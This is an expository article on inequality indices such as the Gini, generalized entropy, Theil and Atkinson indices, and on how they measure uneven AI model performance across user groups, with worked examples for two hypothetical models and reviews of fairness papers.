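# Inequality indices for measuring how unevenly AI models serve different groups

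## What an inequality index measures, and the axioms behind it

An inequality index is a formula that turns a list of amounts into one number, which is zero when all the amounts are the same and rises as they spread apart. Economists developed most of these indices, including the best known, the Gini index, to compare income distributions across countries or over time. Evaluators of AI models have since adopted them. A speech recogniser may transcribe one accent almost perfectly and another badly, and a chatbot may be more helpful in English than in Swahili. An index summarises such differences in one number, which evaluators can report alongside the model's average score.

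Economists judge an inequality index by the formal conditions, or axioms, it meets. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) brought those axioms to machine learning.

### Benefit, unit and function

To produce any such figure, an evaluator chooses what number represents being well served (the benefit), who or what has a benefit (the unit), and which function turns the list of benefits into one number (the index). Most of the literature is about the function. In *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality*, Mages and Rohner (2024) give a model's performance for different user groups as one of their examples. They leave the choice of benefit to domain experts and warn that it influences the resulting notion of inequality.

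Accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly, is the simplest benefit. Word error rate, the usual score for speech recognition, divides the number of transcription errors by the number of words spoken. A high value means poor service, so the evaluator has to reverse the scale before using it as a benefit. Accuracy and error carry the same information, but because accuracy has a ceiling, some indices rank models differently depending on which is used. Users give satisfaction ratings from one to five themselves, and one person's four may not mean the same as another's.

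The unit is either one person or one group represented by its average, and this choice can determine whether an index distinguishes two models. Suppose four groups of equal size use models X and Y. Model X has accuracies of 0.30, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.70 for the four groups, and model Y has 0.45, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.90. Both have an overall accuracy of 0.60. With groups as units, the two lists of values differ. Now suppose the units are people, and each person asks one question that the model gets right (benefit 1) or wrong (benefit 0). Under either model, 60% of people have a 1 and 40% have a 0. The two lists are then identical, so an index that ignores group membership gives X and Y the same value.

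Counting units can go wrong too, for instance when an evaluator treats each account as a person. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two people hold 10 each, and one of them splits the holding into accounts of 9 and 1. The Gini index calculated from the three accounts is 0.30, but the true value for the two people is zero.

### Where the axioms come from

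The axioms began as a fallback for a measure of inequality based on welfare. Dalton (1920), in *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes*, held that economists care about unequal incomes because they reduce total welfare, much as a farmer cares about uneven rainfall because it reduces the crop. Dalton assumed that welfare adds up across people, that it depends on income in the same way for everyone, and that each additional pound adds less welfare than the last. For a given total income, welfare is then highest when incomes are equal, and Dalton defined inequality as the ratio of that maximum to actual welfare.

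Computing the ratio requires the exact function from income to welfare, which nobody knew. So Dalton proposed general principles that any plausible measure should satisfy, taking the most important from Arthur Pigou's *Wealth and Welfare* (1912), and tested the measures then in use against them. Around 1970, Anthony Atkinson and Amartya Sen connected the principles to a theory of social welfare. All of these economists were writing about money, and Dalton's examples are old-age pensions and a tax on large incomes.

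### The axioms one by one

Write x = (x₁, …, xₙ) for the benefits of n units, μ for their mean and I(x) for the index. Two familiar formulas will do for the numerical checks. The Gini index takes the average absolute gap between two units drawn at random and divides it by twice the mean:

G(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²μ)

It is 0.125 for model X and 0.156 for model Y. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.030 for X and 0.034 for Y.

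These numbers are useful mainly for ranking. Cowell (2006), in *Inequality*, observes that economists do not usually argue formally for one version of an index over another, and asks why one should not use the square or the logarithm of the Gini instead. Either would rank X and Y in the same order but change the percentage difference between them, so we can conclude from the Gini that Y is more unequal than X, but not that it is 25% more unequal.

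Anonymity is the condition that only the benefit levels matter, not who receives them:

I(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = I(x₂, x₁, …, xₙ), and likewise for every other reordering.

If X's score of 0.30 falls on the fourth group and not the first, the Gini stays at 0.125.

The population principle makes lists of different lengths comparable. Copying the whole population leaves inequality unchanged:

I(x) = I(x, x) = I(x, x, x), and so on.

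Listing each of X's four scores twice, as if there were eight groups, leaves the Gini at 0.125. Schwartz and Winship, in *The Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality*, report that Martin and Gray objected to this axiom in 1971, arguing that all worst cases should count as equally unequal. If one unit in four holds all the benefit, the distribution is as unequal as it can be for four units. Copying the population leaves two units in eight sharing everything, which is not the worst case for eight, so by Martin and Gray's argument the copied population should score lower. Schwartz and Winship disagree because one person in a thousand holding everything seems to them far more unequal than one person in five. They add that the highest possible value of an index hardly varies with size in large populations. It does vary in small ones. For example, the Gini cannot exceed 0.75 for four groups or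 0.875 for eight.

Zero at equality fixes the bottom of the scale:

I(c, c, …, c) = 0 for any c > 0, and I(x) > 0 for every other list.

Four groups that all score 0.60 have a Gini of zero, and so do four groups that all score 0.10, because the axiom concerns only the spread of the scores, not their level.

The transfer principle, often called the Pigou–Dalton principle, gives an index most of its content. Moving benefit from a better-served to a worse-served unit, without reversing their order, lowers inequality. If xᵢ < xⱼ and 0 < δ ≤ (xⱼ − xᵢ)/2, then

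I(…, xᵢ + δ, …, xⱼ − δ, …) < I(x).

Moving 0.10 from Y's best-served group to one of the groups at 0.45 changes the list to 0.45, 0.55, 0.60, 0.80 and lowers the Gini from 0.156 to 0.115.

Several statistics that seem reasonable fail this test. The mean deviation (the average absolute distance from the mean) does not change when a transfer is between two units on the same side of the mean, which is why Dalton called it a bad measure. A model with accuracies of 0.35, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.90 has a mean deviation of 0.15, and so does model Y, although a transfer of 0.10 from the second group to the first turns the first model's accuracies into model Y's. The standard deviation of logarithms can even rise when a transfer reduces inequality. Schwartz and Winship imagine nine people with one dollar each and a tenth with a million. If the tenth gives half the money to one of the others, the statistic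 rises from 1.8 to 2.28.

Scale invariance deals with lists that have different means. Multiplying every benefit by the same positive number leaves inequality unchanged:

I(λx) = I(x) for every λ > 0.

Halving all of Y's accuracies leaves the Gini at 0.156 but lowers the variance from 0.034 to 0.008. An index that meets this axiom is called relative. The axiom suits incomes because switching from dollars to another currency should not change measured inequality. Cowell finds it less suitable for comparing stages of economic growth, because a change in income shares that counts as an improvement in a poor society might not in a rich one. Dalton rejected it altogether. Under his welfare-based definition of inequality, raising all incomes by the same proportion reduces inequality, provided the gain is real and does not just come from counting in shillings instead of pounds.

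Translation invariance is the rival condition. Adding the same amount to every benefit leaves inequality unchanged:

I(x₁ + c, …, xₙ + c) = I(x₁, …, xₙ).

If each of Y's accuracies rises by 0.05, the variance stays at 0.034, but the Gini falls from 0.156 to 0.144. An index that, like the variance, doesn't change when the same amount is added to every value is called absolute.

No index can be both relative and absolute and also respect transfers. Halving Y's accuracies gives 0.225, 0.225, 0.30 and 0.45, and adding 0.30 to each then gives 0.525, 0.525, 0.60 and 0.75. Under the two invariance axioms, this final list is as unequal as Y. But moving 0.075 from Y's best-served group to each of its two worst-served groups produces the same list, so by the transfer principle it must be less unequal than Y. An evaluator therefore has to choose between the two invariances, or give up both, as Dalton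 did.

Additive decomposability is an optional extra, useful when units fall into larger classes. Total inequality equals a between-group part plus a weighted sum of the inequalities within groups:

I(x) = I_between + Σ_g w_g I(x_g),

where x_g is the list of benefits inside class g, w_g is its weight, and I_between is the inequality that would remain if every unit had the average of its class. Suppose Y's first two groups speak one language and the other two speak another. The language averages are 0.45 and 0.75, and the variance between them is 0.0225. Inside the first language the variance is zero, inside the second it is 0.0225, and each language has a weight of one half. The sum is 0.0225 + 0.01125 = 0.03375, which is Y's variance. The Gini does not split up this way in general.

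### The Lorenz curve

Many functions satisfy the axioms, and a graphical test shows when the choice among them makes no difference. The test uses the Lorenz curve, which orders units from worst served to best served and plots the share of all benefit held by the worst-served fraction of units against that fraction. Under perfect equality the curve is a straight diagonal, because the bottom quarter of units holds a quarter of the benefit and the bottom half holds half. The further the curve falls below the diagonal, the more unequal the distribution. The Gini index is the area between the curve and the diagonal, divided by the area of the triangle under the diagonal.

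| Worst-served fraction of groups | Share of total benefit, model X | Share of total benefit, model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12.5% | 18.75% |
| 50% | 41.7% | 37.5% |
| 75% | 70.8% | 62.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two curves cross at 40% of the groups and 30% of the benefit. Y's curve starts higher, because its worst-served group does better than X's, but X's is higher after the crossing.

The Lorenz curves for model Y before and after the transfer of 0.10 do not cross. After the transfer, Y (0.45, 0.55, 0.60, 0.80) has cumulative shares of 18.75%, 41.7% and 66.7% at the three interior points, equal to the original at one point and higher at the other two. Sen explains in *Poverty, Inequality and Unemployment* that when two curves do not cross and the totals are equal, a finite sequence of transfers from richer to poorer leads from the lower curve to the higher one. Each transfer lowers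 every index that respects the transfer principle, so all such indices rank the two distributions the same way.

The other axioms extend this result to lists with different lengths or means. The population principle allows one to copy each list until the lengths match, and scale invariance allows one to rescale the lists to the same mean. Schwartz and Winship therefore treat the transfer principle, the population principle and scale invariance as equivalent to the rule that the distribution with the higher Lorenz curve is more equal. Absolute indices also follow this rule when the models have equal averages. When the averages differ, only relative indices are guaranteed to follow it, because the Lorenz curve plots shares rather than amounts.

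Atkinson derived the same ordering from social welfare in 1970. Suppose social welfare is the sum of one function applied to each person's income, and we know only that the function rises with income, but more slowly at higher incomes. For a fixed total income, the rankings on which all such welfare functions agree are exactly the Lorenz rankings. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990), in *Inequality and Welfare in Market Economies*, call this result surprising, since economists had seen the Lorenz curve mainly as a descriptive device. Dasgupta, Sen and Starrett (1973), in *Notes on the measurement of inequality*, then showed that welfare doesn't have to be a sum, as long as it rises when income is transferred from a richer person to a poorer one. Serge-Christophe Kolm had published similar ideas in 1969, but according to Aaberge (2017), Atkinson learned of them only after a journal had accepted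 his 1970 article.

The ordering is still the benchmark for new indices. Cascos and Tarsia (2026), in *Integrated expectile-based measures of inequality*, check their family of indices against an equivalent ordering of distributions with equal means.

### When the curves cross

The theorem does not cover models X and Y. Three transfers turn X into Y. The first moves 0.15 from X's second group to its worst-served group, which gives 0.45, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.70. The other two each move 0.10 to the fourth group, one from the second group and one from the third. The first transfer reduces inequality and the other two increase it. The transfer principle determines the direction of each change but not its size, so it cannot determine whether inequality rises or falls overall.

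Those sizes depend on the index. The Gini falls from 0.125 to 0.094 after the first move and then rises to 0.156, so the widening is larger than the narrowing. The Theil index, which comes from information theory, falls from 0.048 to 0.016 and then rises only to 0.044. The comparison also includes the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and the Atkinson index, whose inequality aversion parameter sets how much extra weight the worst-served units get.

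| Index | Model X | Model Y | More unequal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | 0.125 | 0.156 | Y |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.289 | 0.306 | Y |
| Theil | 0.048 | 0.044 | X |
| Atkinson, inequality aversion 1 | 0.056 | 0.042 | X |

All four indices are relative and satisfy anonymity, the population principle, zero at equality and the transfer principle. An evaluator who reports only one of them has in effect decided whether one group far behind the rest is worse than two groups somewhat behind and one far ahead.

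Crossings were common in the income data on which economists first tested these ideas. Schwartz and Winship found that the Lorenz curves crossed for 50 of the 66 possible pairs in Simon Kuznets's figures for twelve countries around 1950. The Gini and the coefficient of variation, both of which respect transfers, ranked ten of the 66 pairs in opposite orders. Curves can cross even when the population is the same, as Sen shows with two surveys of rural consumption in India in 1964–65. The survey in which the poorest tenth had the larger share, 3.77% against 3.48%, also had the higher Gini, 0.32 against 0.29.

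Rankings can also reverse within a single family of indices. In Kuznets's data, the bottom of the Indian distribution had a larger share of income than the bottom of the American one, but the Lorenz curves crossed further up. The Atkinson index therefore ranks the United States as more equal when the inequality aversion parameter is below about 1.75, and India as more equal when it is above that.

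## The case for entropy indices such as Theil's

The main argument for generalized entropy indices is that they split total inequality exactly into a part between groups and a part within them. The Theil index and half the square of the coefficient of variation are both members of this family, given by different settings of the same formula. Members can still disagree about which model is more unequal. The Theil index ranks model X as more unequal than model Y, while the coefficient of variation ranks them the other way.

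### The formula and its parameter

In information theory, entropy measures how evenly a total is spread over its parts. If unit i holds the share sᵢ = xᵢ/(nμ) of the total benefit, the entropy of the shares is −Σᵢ sᵢ ln sᵢ, which reaches its maximum, ln n, when all the shares are equal. In 1967, Henri Theil proposed measuring inequality as this maximum minus the actual entropy. Four equal shares have an entropy of 1.386 and model X's shares have 1.338, so X's Theil index is 0.048.

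The generalized entropy index adds a parameter, α:

GE_α(x) = [ (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ/μ)^α − 1 ] / (α(α − 1)), for any α other than 0 and 1.

At 0 and 1 the denominator vanishes, but the formula approaches a limit in both cases. Three values of α give indices with names of their own:

- α = 0: the mean log deviation, (1/n) Σᵢ ln(μ/xᵢ)
- α = 1: the Theil index, (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ/μ) ln(xᵢ/μ)
- α = 2: half the squared coefficient of variation, which is the variance divided by 2μ²

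All members of the family respect the transfer principle, but α determines how much a transfer counts at different levels of benefit. If a small amount δ moves from unit j to a worse-served unit i, the index falls by about

(δ / (nμ^α)) · (xⱼ^(α−1) − xᵢ^(α−1)) / (α − 1).

At α = 2, the effect of a transfer on the index depends only on the gap xⱼ − xᵢ. Moving one percentage point of accuracy from a group at 0.90 to a group at 0.70 lowers the index as much as moving it from a group at 0.40 to one at 0.20. At α = 1, the effect depends on the ratio instead of the gap, and the transfer between the two lower-accuracy groups lowers the index 2.8 times as much as the other. At α = 0, it lowers the index 7.9 times as much. Above α = 2, the transfer between the two higher-accuracy groups has the larger effect, and at α = 3 it lowers the index 2.7 times as much.

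Models X and Y differ in just this respect, since X has one group far below the rest and Y has one far above.

| α | Model X | Model Y | More unequal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.0714 | 0.0417 | X |
| 0 | 0.0577 | 0.0425 | X |
| 1 | 0.0482 | 0.0442 | X |
| 1.4 | 0.0453 | 0.0451 | X |
| 1.5 | 0.0447 | 0.0454 | Y |
| 2 | 0.0417 | 0.0469 | Y |
| 3 | 0.0370 | 0.0508 | Y |

The verdict changes once, between 1.4 and 1.5.

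### Shorrocks's theorem

*The Class of Additively Decomposable Inequality Measures* (Shorrocks, 1980) provides the theoretical support for the generalized entropy family. It shows that an additively decomposable index must belong to this family for some α, up to a positive constant, if it varies smoothly with the benefits and satisfies anonymity, zero at equality, the population principle and scale invariance.

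Fine (2019), in *A Note on the Relationship between Additive Separability and Decomposability*, retraces the argument. Decomposability has to hold for every way of dividing the units into groups, including divisions into very small ones. That alone forces the index into the form

I(x) = (1/θ(μ, n)) Σᵢ [f(xᵢ) − f(μ)],

where f is a strictly convex function and θ is a scaling factor that depends only on the mean and the number of units. The same θ determines the weight of each group in the within-group part, θ(μ_g, n_g)/θ(μ, n), so nobody is free to choose the weights separately. Scale invariance then turns into a differential equation for f. Its solutions are a power of x, the logarithm of x, and x times its logarithm, plus linear terms that cancel in the sum. These are the three cases of the generalized entropy formula.

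Speicher and colleagues cite this theorem as a reason for using the family in machine learning, but they omit the decomposability condition. They wrongly state that generalized entropy is the only differentiable family that satisfies the population principle and scale invariance. Adding the Theil index to half the squared coefficient of variation gives a smooth index that meets both conditions and respects transfers, yet does not correspond to any single value of α. It fails only decomposability, because its two components need different within-group weights. If an evaluator does not want to split inequality into parts, Shorrocks's theorem gives no reason to prefer an entropy index.

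*Inequality Decomposition by Population Subgroups* (Shorrocks, 1984) sets a weaker requirement than additive decomposability, which more indices meet. It requires only that total inequality can be computed from the size, mean and inequality of each group. Every index that allows this is an increasing transformation of an additively decomposable one. According to the World Bank handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, the Atkinson indices meet this requirement but the Gini does not. The handbook also gives the practical reason for wanting such a property. If inequality rises within one group and falls in no other, while every group keeps its size and mean, one would expect total inequality to rise. It must rise under an additively decomposable index, because the between-group part and the weights stay the same.

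Methods based on the Shapley value can also split any inequality index, even the Gini, into parts that add up to the total. The Shapley value is a rule from game theory that averages each factor's marginal contribution over all orders in which one could introduce the factors. Komarova (2026) describes these methods in *Understanding Classical Decomposability of Inequality Measures* and points out that the parts are average marginal effects, not the inequality that exists between or within groups.

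### How the split works

The decomposition takes three lines of algebra. For a unit i in group g, write xᵢ/μ as (μ_g/μ)(xᵢ/μ_g). By the definition of the index, the average of (xᵢ/μ_g)^α inside group g is 1 + α(α − 1)GE_α(x_g). Averaging over all the groups, subtracting 1 and dividing by α(α − 1) gives

GE_α(x) = Σ_g w_g GE_α(x_g) + [ Σ_g (n_g/n)(μ_g/μ)^α − 1 ] / (α(α − 1)), with w_g = (n_g/n)(μ_g/μ)^α.

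The second term is the between-group part. Each weight w_g combines a group's size with its relative benefit, and α determines how much the relative benefit counts. The weight equals the group's share of the population when α = 0, because relative benefit then has no effect, and its share of the total benefit when α = 1.

Rearranging the between-group term shows what the weights add up to:

Σ_g w_g = 1 + α(α − 1) × (between-group part).

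Unless all the groups have the same mean, the weights sum to 1 only when α is 0 or 1. Bourguignon (1979) had already studied decomposable measures in terms of their weights in *Decomposable Income Inequality Measures*. As Komarova recounts, the mean log deviation is the only such measure whose weights are population shares, and the Theil index is the only one whose weights are income shares.

Model Y's two languages, the first with accuracies of 0.45 and 0.45 and the second with 0.60 and 0.90, show the difference.

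| α | Weight, first language | Weight, second language | Sum of weights | Between languages | Within languages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.0323 | 0.0102 | 0.0425 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1 | 0.0316 | 0.0126 | 0.0442 |
| 2 | 0.28125 | 0.78125 | 1.0625 | 0.0313 | 0.0156 | 0.0469 |

The within-group part is a weighted average of the inequalities inside the groups when the weights sum to 1. At α = 2 it isn't an average, because the sum of the weights rises as the gap between the languages widens.

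Even at α = 1, the within-group and between-group parts are not independent. If the developer rescales the accuracies in each language so that both languages average 0.60, the between-group part falls to zero and the relative inequality within each language stays the same. At α = 0, the within-group part stays at 0.0102, so the total falls by exactly the original between-group part. But the within-group part falls from 0.0126 to 0.0101 at α = 1, and from 0.0156 to 0.0100 at α = 2. Therefore, only with the mean log deviation (α = 0) can an evaluator read the between-group part as the inequality that would disappear if the group averages were equal.

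Some designers have chosen entropy indices solely because they can be decomposed. In *IF-City*, Lyu, Lu and colleagues (2022) built a tool that shows urban planners how a neighbourhood plan distributes access to parks, schools and other amenities. They rejected the Gini index because it does not show whether inequality comes from the top or the bottom, and the Atkinson index because it does not show which groups are worst off.

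### Entropy as a measure of unfair decisions

Speicher and colleagues applied the family to classifiers that make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. The label 1 stands for the favourable outcome. Each person has a true label yᵢ, the outcome they deserve, and a predicted label ŷᵢ, the outcome they get. The benefit is

bᵢ = ŷᵢ − yᵢ + 1.

A correct decision gives a benefit of 1. An undeserved favourable decision (a false positive) gives 2, and the wrongful denial of a favourable one (a false negative) gives 0. The paper notes that other numbers could express the same order of preference. It uses α = 2 in all its calculations.

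Their worked example has ten people in three groups of two, four and four. Classifier C1 makes two false positives and two false negatives. The benefits of the three groups are (1, 1), (1, 0, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 1, 0), with an overall mean of 1, and the index is

½ × (14/10 − 1) = 0.2.

The group means are 1, 1.25 and 0.75. Replacing each person's benefit with their group's mean gives a between-group part of 0.025, which leaves 0.175 within groups. Of that 0.175, the group with mean 1.25 contributes 0.1375, the group with mean 0.75 contributes 0.0375 and the group of two contributes nothing.

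Classifier C2 makes six errors on the same people, three in each direction, and has a total of 0.3. The benefits in the three groups are (0, 2), (2, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 2, 1, 1), so each group's mean is 1 and the between-group part is zero. An engineer who looked only at differences between groups would choose C2, although its total is higher. C2 also misjudges both members of the smallest group but only half of each larger group. The between-group part doesn't reflect this because undeserved loans and wrongful refusals cancel out in each group's mean.

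The paper's central proposition generalises the conflict between the two goals. Among the classifiers that reach a required level of accuracy, let A have the lowest total unfairness and B the lowest between-group part. If their between-group parts differ, B has both a higher within-group part and a higher total than A. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, because if B's total were no higher than A's, B would also minimise the total. The proposition shows that pursuing only group equality can increase unfairness within groups and overall, but not by how much.

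If all of a classifier's labels may be flipped, a classifier with zero unfairness exists only where one with zero error does. When the data do not allow perfect prediction, the fairest classifier can be very inaccurate. Suppose 10% of a set of indistinguishable applicants deserve a loan. Refusing everyone is 90% accurate and has an index of 0.056. Accepting everyone is only 10% accurate but has a lower index, 0.012, because most people then share the same undeserved benefit and the mean is higher. The index therefore favors wrongly accepting applicants over wrongly refusing them, which few lenders would accept as a definition of fairness.

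The experiments used two standard data sets, Adult and COMPAS. Adult covers 44,434 people, and the task is to predict from 11 features whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS covers 5,786 criminal defendants, and the task is to predict from five features whether each will commit a crime within two years. Speicher and colleagues trained logistic regression, a support vector machine and a random forest, and averaged the results over ten random splits into training and test data. They then varied the share of people whom each classifier rejected.

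An oracle that knew every true label reached zero unfairness when it was perfectly accurate, which meant rejecting about 75% of people in the Adult dataset and 45% in COMPAS. As the trained classifiers rejected more people, their unfairness kept rising, while their accuracy rose and then fell. Differences between groups defined by race and gender made up a small part of total unfairness. For logistic regression on COMPAS, total unfairness peaked near 0.6 and the between-group part peaked at 0.01.

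This contrast means less than it appears to. The peak of about 0.6 is the index's value when a classifier rejects every defendant and 55% deserve a favourable decision. At their normal settings, the three classifiers had accuracies of 66%, 67% and 65% and totals of 0.145, 0.151 and 0.134. When false positives and false negatives are equally common, the mean benefit is 1 and the index at α = 2 is half the error rate, as with C1 (four errors in ten, 0.2) and C2 (six in ten, 0.3). An accuracy of 66% would then give 0.17. Most of the within-group part therefore reflects the fact that the classifier makes mistakes, which make outcomes unequal even when they fall on people at random.

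In the last experiment, the researchers trained logistic regressions on COMPAS using an existing method for equalising false negative rates between white and non-white defendants. They tightened the constraint in steps of 0.05, from a factor of 1 (no constraint) to 0. As the between-group part shrank, the within-group part for white defendants rose almost continuously. Total unfairness went up as the factor fell from 0.8 to 0.6. This confirms that the conflict occurs in practice, though the evidence comes from one method, one data set and part of the factor's range.

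### Training under an entropy limit

Speicher and colleagues used the index to compare finished classifiers. *A Fair Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalized Entropy* (Jin, Gim and colleagues, 2023) uses it in training, by choosing the classifier with the lowest error among those whose generalized entropy does not exceed a limit γ. A classifier can meet this limit on its training sample but exceed it on new people. Jin and colleagues proved that, with a large enough sample, the value measured on the sample is very likely to be close to the true value. To prove this, they had to extend the index from a finite list of people to a probability distribution.

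They also made the benefit function more flexible. A correct decision gives c, a false positive c + a and a false negative c − a, with c − a at least 1. Every benefit is then above zero, which makes α = 0, the mean log deviation, usable. If false negatives had a benefit of 0, a single one would make that index infinite. But the choice of a and c changes the result. Benefits of 1, 2 and 3 instead of 0, 1 and 2 lower C1's index from 0.2 to 0.05. A limit such as γ = 0.1 therefore means little until someone has settled how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a correct decision. The paper's guidance on a and c leaves this open because it is statistical, aimed at keeping the sample value close to the true one.

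Jin and colleagues also find that the between-group part is zero when every group has the same fraction of false positives and the same fraction of false negatives. It can be zero even when these fractions differ between groups, as C2 shows.

### Choosing alpha

An evaluator who reports that Y is more equal than X has to justify setting α to 1 rather than 2. Speicher and colleagues give no ethical argument for choosing 2, but economists have offered several ways to narrow the range of α.

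One is to keep α below 2, which rules out values at which transfers among the well served count at least as much as equal transfers among the badly served. Magdalou, in *Income inequality measurement*, gives this restriction a basis in welfare by interpreting the rate at which the function f rises in Shorrocks's formula as a person's utility. The index then respects the transfer principle whenever utility rises with income. It gives priority to transfers lower down whenever utility also rises more slowly at higher incomes, which happens exactly when α is below 2. The restriction excludes the setting that Speicher and colleagues used, but it leaves the comparison of X and Y unsettled, because the result changes at an α of about 1.42.

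Fine finds that Atkinson's assumptions about social welfare allow fewer functional forms than Shorrocks's assumptions do. They exclude x ln x, the form that produces the Theil index. An evaluator who wants the ranking to follow from a welfare function of Atkinson's kind must therefore take α below 1, and Y is more equal for all such values.

Decomposition supports a parameter of 0 or 1, and 0 in particular if the between-group part is meant to measure how much inequality would disappear if all groups had the same average. Cowell and Flachaire (2018), in *Inequality Measurement and the Rich*, support 0 for a different reason. They propose that inequality should rise whenever one person's income moves further from the point of equality and nothing else changes. In their example, the incomes are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, with a mean of 4.86, and the fifth person's income rises from 5 to 7. The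 Gini falls from 0.361 to 0.357 and the Theil index from 0.216 to 0.214, because the higher mean in the denominator outweighs the wider spread. The mean log deviation, which has parameter 0, rises from 0.254 to 0.263. Cowell and Flachaire prove that it is the only relative index that satisfies both their principle and the transfer principle.

It is less clear whether their principle suits AI models. Suppose a developer raises the accuracy of Y's third group from 0.60 to 0.65 and changes nothing for the others. The mean log deviation rises from 0.0425 to 0.0431, while the Theil index falls from 0.0442 to 0.0439. Someone who objects to any widening of the gap above the average will prefer the mean log deviation here, but someone who sees the change as a gain for one group that harms no other may not.

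The mean log deviation is also infinite if any unit has a benefit of zero. This is rarely a problem for economists who study incomes, but zeros occur when the units are people and the model answers some of their questions wrongly, or when a small group's test sample contains no correct answer. The Theil index remains finite in these cases. If none of these arguments determines a single value of α, an evaluator can report the range of α over which the ranking holds. For X and Y, that range is every value up to about 1.42, which includes both settings whose weights sum to 1.

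## The case for the Atkinson index

With an entropy index, the evaluator picks the formula first and then looks for reasons to prefer one value of α. In his 1970 article on inequality, Anthony Atkinson instead starts with how much priority the worst off should have and derives the index from that. *Tony Atkinson and His Legacy* (Aaberge, Bourguignon et al., 2017) recounts his argument that underlying any measure of income inequality there "is some concept of social welfare", and that this concept should be the real concern. An evaluator who avoids the subject still applies the view of welfare that somebody else built into the formula.

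### From a view of welfare to an index

Atkinson started from Dalton's idea of measuring inequality by the share of potential welfare lost to it, and fixed a flaw: adding a constant to welfare changes Dalton's measure, even though distributions still rank in the same order. For example, if an accuracy of x produces welfare of √x, Model X loses 1.3% of its potential welfare to inequality. If it produces welfare of 1 + √x, the loss is 0.6%. Schwartz and Winship explain that Dalton's ratio makes sense only if welfare has a true zero, which may be impossible to find.

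Atkinson therefore measured the loss in units of income. The central concept is the equally distributed equivalent, the benefit level that, if everyone had it, would be as good overall as the actual unequal distribution. If u(x) is the value placed on a benefit of x, the equivalent e solves

u(e) = (1/n) Σᵢ u(xᵢ),

and the index is the proportion by which e falls short of the mean:

I(x) = 1 − e/μ.

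With u(x) = √x, the square roots of model X's four scores average 0.764, and squaring that average gives e = 0.584. With u(x) = 1 + √x, the extra 1 appears on both sides of the equation for e and cancels, so the index is 0.026 in both cases.

The function u has to rise more and more slowly, or transfers to worse-served units would not lower the index. Scale invariance settles the rest. Halving every benefit must also halve e, and only powers of x and the logarithm have that property. The result is a family with one parameter, the inequality aversion ε:

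A_ε(x) = 1 − (1/μ) · [ (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ^(1−ε) ]^(1/(1−ε)), for ε > 0 and ε ≠ 1

A₁(x) = 1 − (x₁ · x₂ · … · xₙ)^(1/n) / μ

The parameter ε sets how much more a gain counts when it goes to a badly served unit. At ε = 1, a gain of one percentage point in accuracy for X's worst-served group, which is at 0.30, counts 2.3 times as much as the same gain for a group at 0.70. At ε = 2, it counts 5.4 times as much.

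| ε | Equivalent, model X | Index, model X | Equivalent, model Y | Index, model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.584 | 0.026 | 0.587 | 0.021 |
| 1 | 0.566 | 0.056 | 0.575 | 0.042 |
| 2 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 0.554 | 0.077 |
| 5 | 0.414 | 0.310 | 0.512 | 0.146 |
| no upper limit | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.250 |

X's index of 0.125 at ε = 2 means that someone with this level of aversion to inequality would give up 12.5% of the average accuracy to have the rest spread equally. X averages 60%, so that person would consider a model that scored 52.5% for all four groups just as good. X's Theil index of 0.048 can't be interpreted this way. As ε grows without limit, only the worst-served group counts.

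The Gini index also has an equally distributed equivalent. *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) describes the welfare function behind it, a sum that weights each income by its rank, with the largest weight on the lowest. The equivalent is μ(1 − G), or 0.525 for X and 0.506 for Y. The Gini and the Atkinson index at ε = 2 therefore give the same welfare loss from inequality for X but different losses for Y. The Gini's welfare function supports Atkinson's claim that other indices also imply a view of welfare. But the claim is only a limited argument for his own index, because starting from a view of welfare leads to his formula only for someone who accepts a sum of equally weighted terms. Aaberge and colleagues find the welfare justification that later economists found for the Gini as convincing as Atkinson's.

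### The link to entropy indices

When α = 1 − ε, each Atkinson index is a rescaled generalized entropy index:

1 − A_ε = [ 1 + α(α − 1) GE_α ]^(1/α), or e^(−GE₀) when ε = 1.

For X at ε = 2, the entropy index is 0.0714, the bracket is 1.143 and its reciprocal is 0.875, so the Atkinson index is 1 − 0.875 = 0.125, as in the table. Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, prove that the two indices rank distributions the same way for α between 0 and 1, and the formula extends this to every α below 1. The advantage of the Atkinson index is therefore its interpretation.

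The rescaling costs the index its additive split. Семенов (Semenov), in *Індекс нерівності Аткінсона, його властивості та соціальна інтерпретація*, sets out a multiplicative one in its place:

1 − A = (1 − A_within) × (1 − A_between).

At ε = 1, model Y's index for its two languages is 0.042, with a between-group part of 0.032 and a within-group part of 0.010. The parts combine by multiplication, since (1 − 0.032) × (1 − 0.010) = 0.958, which is 1 − 0.042. The two parts are independent only at ε = 1, which corresponds to the mean log deviation.

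### The index in LinkedIn's experiments

Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, applied the Atkinson index to A/B tests at LinkedIn. In an A/B test, a company gives a new feature to some users (the treatment group) but not others (the control group), and usually compares the two groups' averages. They also compared the two groups' Atkinson indices, calculated from benefits such as the number of visits or job applications per member. They wanted to catch features that widen gaps between people the law doesn't distinguish, such as members with strong and weak professional networks.

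A difference between two indices can be due to chance, so they derived a formula for its variance. On LinkedIn's own data, estimates from repeated resampling were typically within 4% of the formula. (The test statistic as printed divides the difference by its variance. It should be the square root of the variance.)

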